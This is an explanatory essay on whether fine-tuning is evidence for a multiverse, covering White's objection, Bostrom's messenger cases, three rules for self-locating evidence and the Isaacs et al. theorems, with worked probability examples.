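White accepts that "some universe permits life" would be evidence for a multiverse, but denies that "α permits life" is. So once we know that some universe permits life, learning that α does must lower the probability of a multiverse. Bostrom points out that learning the same about another universe, β, would then have to raise it. He doesn't think our living in α can justify this difference, since we live there only because α permits life.

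But White's setup does justify it. Suppose there is either one universe, α, or two, α and β, with equal probability, and each has a 1/10 chance of permitting life. Learning only that some universe permits life raises the probability of two universes from 50 to 66 per cent. Learning that α permits life leaves it at 50 per cent, while learning that β permits life raises it to 100 per cent, because β exists only if there are two universes.

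The symmetry returns if a single universe could equally well have been α or β. The chance that α exists and permits life is then 5 per cent with one universe and 10 per cent with two. Life in α therefore raises the probability of two universes to 67 per cent, and so does life in β. Bostrom's argument thus shows how much White's conclusion depends on assuming that α exists, though it doesn't refute White.

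### Chance and credence

White compares universes to independent rolls of a die. Bostrom replies that they may not be independent. For example, bubble universes in inflation theory arise from a common background space, so the properties of one could carry information about the others.

Bostrom also argues that outcomes can be independent in physical chance without being independent in rational credence, the confidence a reasonable person should have. Suppose there are three equally probable worlds, each containing a big universe (a, b or c) and a small one (d or e). The first world contains a and d, the second b and e, and the third c and e. If you learn that you live in e, you can rule out the first world. The probability that the big universe is b or c then rises from 2/3 to 1, although neither universe affected the other.

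This shows that White needs more than causal independence. It doesn't show that White is wrong, because White also assumes that we know α's chance of permitting life, and credence normally follows a known chance. Isaacs and colleagues describe a case in which credence should differ from a known chance. Suppose there are two universes, each with a 1/10 chance of life. Someone names the first universe Lucky if it has life, and names the second Lucky if the first does not. Whichever universe gets the name had a 1/10 chance of life. Yet we should be 19 per cent confident that Lucky has life, since that is the chance that at least one of the two does.

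We introduced "α" as a name for the universe we live in, so it may work somewhat like "Lucky". Isaacs and colleagues don't claim that the two names work exactly alike. It is unclear, for example, what "α" would have named if no life had existed. They conclude only that White can't infer the credence from the chance.

### The angel and the messenger

Defenders of the multiverse argument often start from the idea that fine-tuning is surprising. Critics of van Inwagen's straw lottery object that you could have thought beforehand about drawing the shortest straw, but nobody could have thought about life before it existed. In reply, Bostrom imagines a person who has lain unconscious in an incubator since the beginning of time, in an otherwise lifeless universe. A machine draws a straw, and she wakes only if it is the shortest. Bostrom thinks she should still find the draw surprising, but admits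 that the case is less obvious than van Inwagen's.

Bostrom nevertheless gives up on surprise as a basis for the argument. On the best account he can find, an improbable event is surprising only if some reasonably plausible alternative would have made it probable. So we would have to know whether a multiverse makes our evidence probable before calling fine-tuning surprising in this sense. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, argues that fine-tuning needs explaining, but that alone wouldn't settle whether it supports a multiverse.

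To work out the probabilities directly, Bostrom imagines that you are an angel. God has gone away to create either one universe or many, and you think the two equally likely. A messenger returns and tells you that α exists. What you should infer depends on how the messenger came to report on α:

| Case | What the messenger did | Is the report evidence for many universes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visited one of the universes God had made | No |
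| 2 | Went to find out whether α in particular existed | Yes |
| 3a | Looked for a universe with observers, when God had made sure there was at least one | No |
| 3b | Looked for a universe with observers, when each universe had only a small chance of containing any | Yes |

In Case 1 the messenger was bound to report on some universe, and it happened to be α. In Case 2 the messenger chose α from all the possible universes, and α was more likely to exist if God made many. Bostrom says that Case 2 doesn't match our situation, because nobody picked α from a list of possible universes and then checked whether it existed. Case 1 doesn't match it either, because the messenger could have reported on a universe without observers, and we could not have observed one. Bostrom therefore prefers Case 3.

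Suppose that in Case 3b each universe has a 1/10 chance of containing observers. With one universe, the chance that the messenger finds any is 0.1. With ten, it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. If you began with even odds, you should now be about 87 per cent confident that there are ten. But, as with McGrath's players, the evidence hardly distinguishes 100 universes from 1,000, with a Bayes factor of about 1.00003. The evidence favours theories on which there are likely to be some observers, but among those theories it doesn't favour the ones with more inhabited universes.

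The messenger's naming α makes no difference, just as the sleeper's naming Asha made none in McGrath's example. α is ten times as likely to exist with ten universes as with one, but the messenger might have reported on a different universe, which brings the factor back down to about 6.5.

Bostrom and Bradley therefore explain the support differently. Bostrom agrees that a multiverse makes α more likely to exist, but denies that this is the reason to believe in one. A multiverse also makes α more likely to exist in Case 3a, where the report is no evidence for a multiverse. It would likewise make a universe containing only chaotic light more likely to exist, and Bostrom thinks that such a universe's existence would give no reason to believe in others. Case 3b avoids this problem because the messenger would never have reported on a universe of that kind.

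Bostrom allows an exception if some feature of α is itself evidence for other universes. For example, the simplest physical theory that fits α might also imply many universes. That would be good evidence for them, but it would be ordinary scientific evidence that doesn't depend on the selection effect.

Case 3b is weak as a reply to White because the angel would have heard about any inhabited universe. This is White's converse selection effect, which White denies holds for us. Bostrom says only that our evidence has the same bias as the messenger's reports. Defending that claim requires a general account of how to reason from facts about oneself.

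### Three rules for evidence about oneself

Philosophers call such facts self-locating evidence. They tell you who or where you are, beyond what the world as a whole contains. Isaacs and colleagues compare three rules for using them. Each rule starts with probabilities for complete descriptions of the world, multiplies each by a weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rules differ in the weight:

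- **Compartmentalized Conditionalization:** 1 if anybody in that world has your evidence, and 0 if nobody does.
- **Self-Indication:** the number of observers in that world who have your evidence.
- **Self-Sampling:** the proportion of all observers in that world who have your evidence, or 0 if there are no observers.

For example, suppose three worlds are equally likely. The first contains one person in a black room, the second contains one person in a white room, and the third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out the second world. The probability of the third is then 1/2 under Compartmentalized Conditionalization, 2/3 under Self-Indication and 2/5 under Self-Sampling.

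Isaacs and colleagues apply the rules to a choice between one universe and four. Each universe is a room, equally likely to be black, white, red or green, and has a 1/10 chance of containing one person. You find yourself in a black room, where the colour represents all the ordinary details of your life. For comparison, they also consider a version without fine-tuning, in which every room is certain to contain someone. The Bayes factors for four universes are:

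| Rule | Life certain in each universe | Life has a 1/10 chance in each |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized Conditionalization | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Self-Indication | 4 | 4 |
| Self-Sampling | 1 | 3.4 |

With fine-tuning, all three rules favour four universes. Self-Sampling's figure is the chance of at least one inhabited universe among four, about 0.34, divided by the chance with one, 0.1. The same calculation gives the Bayes factors for Bostrom's messenger and McGrath's sleeper. Self-Indication instead gives the same kind of result as the earlier bet with new recruits, where 25 sleepers made it 25 times as likely that any given winner was in a large session.

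### White's postscript

White had already discussed something like Self-Indication in a 2003 postscript to the original paper. White regretted using the name α and asked, in the first person, whether other universes would make it more likely that *I* would observe anything. An imagined opponent says yes, because more universes contain more living creatures, which gives me more chances to be one of them.

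White replies, as in the objection to Bradley, that this argument makes fine-tuning irrelevant, because it would work just as well if every universe were certain to produce life. White adds that fine-tuning would weaken the argument, because extra universes add fewer living creatures when life is rare.

According to Isaacs and colleagues, White is right about irrelevance but wrong about weakening. If life is certain, the expected number of observers is 4 in four universes and 1 in a single universe. If life has a 1/10 chance, the expected numbers are 0.4 and 0.1. The ratio is 4 in both cases, because rarity reduces both numbers by the same factor.

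They also point out that a defender of the multiverse doesn't have to count chances to exist. The other two rules require only that I am more likely to observe something if there is at least one observer than if there are none, and under both, fine-tuning strengthens the case for a multiverse. The postscript is therefore a good objection to calling Self-Indication a fine-tuning argument, but it doesn't show that the multiverse lacks support.

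### Do the rules agree for a good reason?

All three rules have serious problems, which makes their agreement less impressive:

- **Compartmentalized Conditionalization** makes almost any detailed experience evidence for a multiverse. Isaacs and colleagues imagine reading a 410-page book of random letters. Somebody is far more likely to read exactly that book if there are 10^100 universes than if there is one. Under this rule, reading it would raise the probability of such a multiverse from one in a million to near certainty.
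- **Self-Indication** favours a trillion universes over one by a factor of a trillion, whether or not life is rare.
- **Self-Sampling** can make us far too pessimistic. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that a device will destroy humanity in 2200, and that otherwise we will spread through space for a billion years. We would be a tiny proportion of all the people in the second future, so the rule makes us almost certain that the device will go off. The rule also depends on whether ants or supercomputers count as observers.

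Isaacs and colleagues prove two theorems that apply to any rule meeting certain conditions. They assume that universes are independent and that any given character is equally likely in each universe, however many universes there are. They also assume that people in exactly similar universes have the same evidence, and that we are certain somebody exists. Finally, they assume that if two possible worlds have matching inhabited universes, our evidence can't favour one over the other, so adding empty universes to a world doesn't change how well our evidence supports it.

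By the first theorem, our evidence favours n universes over one for any n between 1 and 1/p, where p is the chance of life in a single universe. The case of two universes with p = 1/10 shows how the proof works. The chance that exactly one universe is inhabited is 10 per cent if there is one universe, and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, if there are two. By the last assumption, our evidence doesn't distinguish a lone inhabited universe from an inhabited universe alongside an empty one. The Bayes factor for two universes over one is therefore at least 1.8, since the possibility that both are inhabited can only increase it.

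The second theorem covers multiverses of any size, but it also assumes that if every universe were inhabited, our evidence would not favour there being only one. Isaacs and colleagues are less sure of this assumption. Under Self-Sampling, for instance, finding that our universe had unusually few inhabitants could favour a single universe.

White can avoid these results by rejecting the assumption about empty universes. Half of the 18 per cent comes from cases where α is inhabited and β is empty, and half from the reverse. White would count only the first half, so an empty companion universe would make a difference.

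That is how Jane should reason in White's story, because there she could have been one of the people who slept through. Self-Sampling gives the same result if we count the sleepers as observers. The expected proportion who wake is then 1/36 in sessions of any size, so Jane's waking has a Bayes factor of 1. But an empty universe contains nobody we might have been. White would have to say that α might have been the empty one, which again assumes that α exists.

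### What fine-tuning adds

The anonymous paper *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* agrees with Boyce that a fine-tuning argument should take α's existence as background. It therefore objects that Isaacs and colleagues test the wrong claim, "I exist in a fine-tuned universe", because that claim includes the information that α exists. The question is whether anything else in the claim supports a multiverse.

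The paper tests this with two rooms. Each room exists only if a separate coin lands heads, and contains a sleeper who wakes only if a pair of dice lands on a double six. Jane wakes without knowing which sleeper she is. To find the probability of a statement containing words like "I" or "this room", the paper calculates the probability of the statement as understood from each position an observer might be in, then averages the results. The simplest version gives every position equal weight and leads to the same conclusions as Self-Indication. Another version weights positions as Self-Sampling does.

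| What Jane takes into account | Probability of two rooms, equal weights | Probability of two rooms, Self-Sampling weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rules of the game | 25% | 25% |
| This room exists | 50% | 50% |
| I am awake in this room | 50% | 50% |
| I am in this particular position | 50% | 49.65% |

All the support for a second room comes from the fact that this room exists. Once Jane takes this room's existence as given, her waking adds no further support, and under Self-Sampling her exact position counts very slightly against a second room. The paper concludes that a good argument for a multiverse would probably have to start from our universe's existence rather than its fine-tuning.

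This is a reasonable defence of White's narrower claim, but it leaves Jane with the same final beliefs as the rules that Isaacs and colleagues use. The two sides differ only over which part of the evidence raises the probability of two rooms. If she knew only that there was at least one room, that probability would be 1/3. Self-Indication multiplies the odds by 2, giving 50 per cent, and Self-Sampling multiplies them by about 1.97, giving 49.65 per cent.

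Even that credit is doubtful under Self-Sampling. If both sleepers were certain to wake, the last figure in the table would be 33 per cent instead of 49.65, so the rarity of waking makes a large difference to what Jane should finally believe. The paper describes this as fine-tuning reducing a loss, but the rarity still leaves Jane more confident of a second room than she would otherwise be. Under Self-Indication the final figure is 50 per cent either way, so White's complaint about irrelevance stands.

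White still has defenders. Boyce and Swenson, in *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse*, argue that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favour a single universe. In a December 2025 talk, *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*, Boyce challenged the use of analogies in which a selection effect makes one improbable event evidence of many trials.

Others reject the multiverse argument without accepting White's objection. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, says the usual comparison is unfair because the multiverse hypothesis explains where the constants come from, while the single-universe hypothesis takes them as given. A fairer rival would be a theory of one universe that explains its constants, and there may be many such theories that nobody has thought of. If so, a large Bayes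 factor against a single universe with random constants needn't be a large one against single-universe theories in general.

### Could the question have no answer?

Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, suggests that accepted standards of rationality may not settle whether the multiverse argument is a fallacy. The usual analogies don't settle it either, because each side can design one that assumes its own view. Bradley's urn may hold several balls, and any small one can come out. The physicist Klaas Landsman prefers many urns, each holding one ball, with an observer who can look into only one. To choose between these analogies, we would have to decide whether we could have lived in another universe, which is already part of the dispute.

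Friederich looks for a less artificial case in our own ancestry. Over the last 500 million years, every one of our ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, although many of their siblings did not. Natural selection explains why animals in general are well adapted, but it doesn't fully explain this unbroken run of success. One response is that we single out these animals because we descend from them, so they had to be successful. Another is that they were lucky. Biologists don't need to choose between these responses, because they have independent evidence that the unsuccessful siblings existed. Friederich thinks that without this evidence, someone could consistently call it an inverse gambler's fallacy to infer from our ancestors' success that those siblings existed.

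The 2022 theorems partly resolve this doubt because they rest on a short list of assumptions rather than a choice between stories. But one can still question whether rationality requires those assumptions, especially the one about empty universes. Isaacs and colleagues themselves say there is no settled method for reasoning from self-locating evidence.

Independent evidence of other universes would make the dispute much less important, as it has for planets. Friederich mentions that a collision with another bubble universe might have left detectable traces in ours. If the other universes never touched ours, we would have to test multiverse theories by what they predict a typical observer would see. That requires deciding who counts as an observer and what "typical" means if there are infinitely many.
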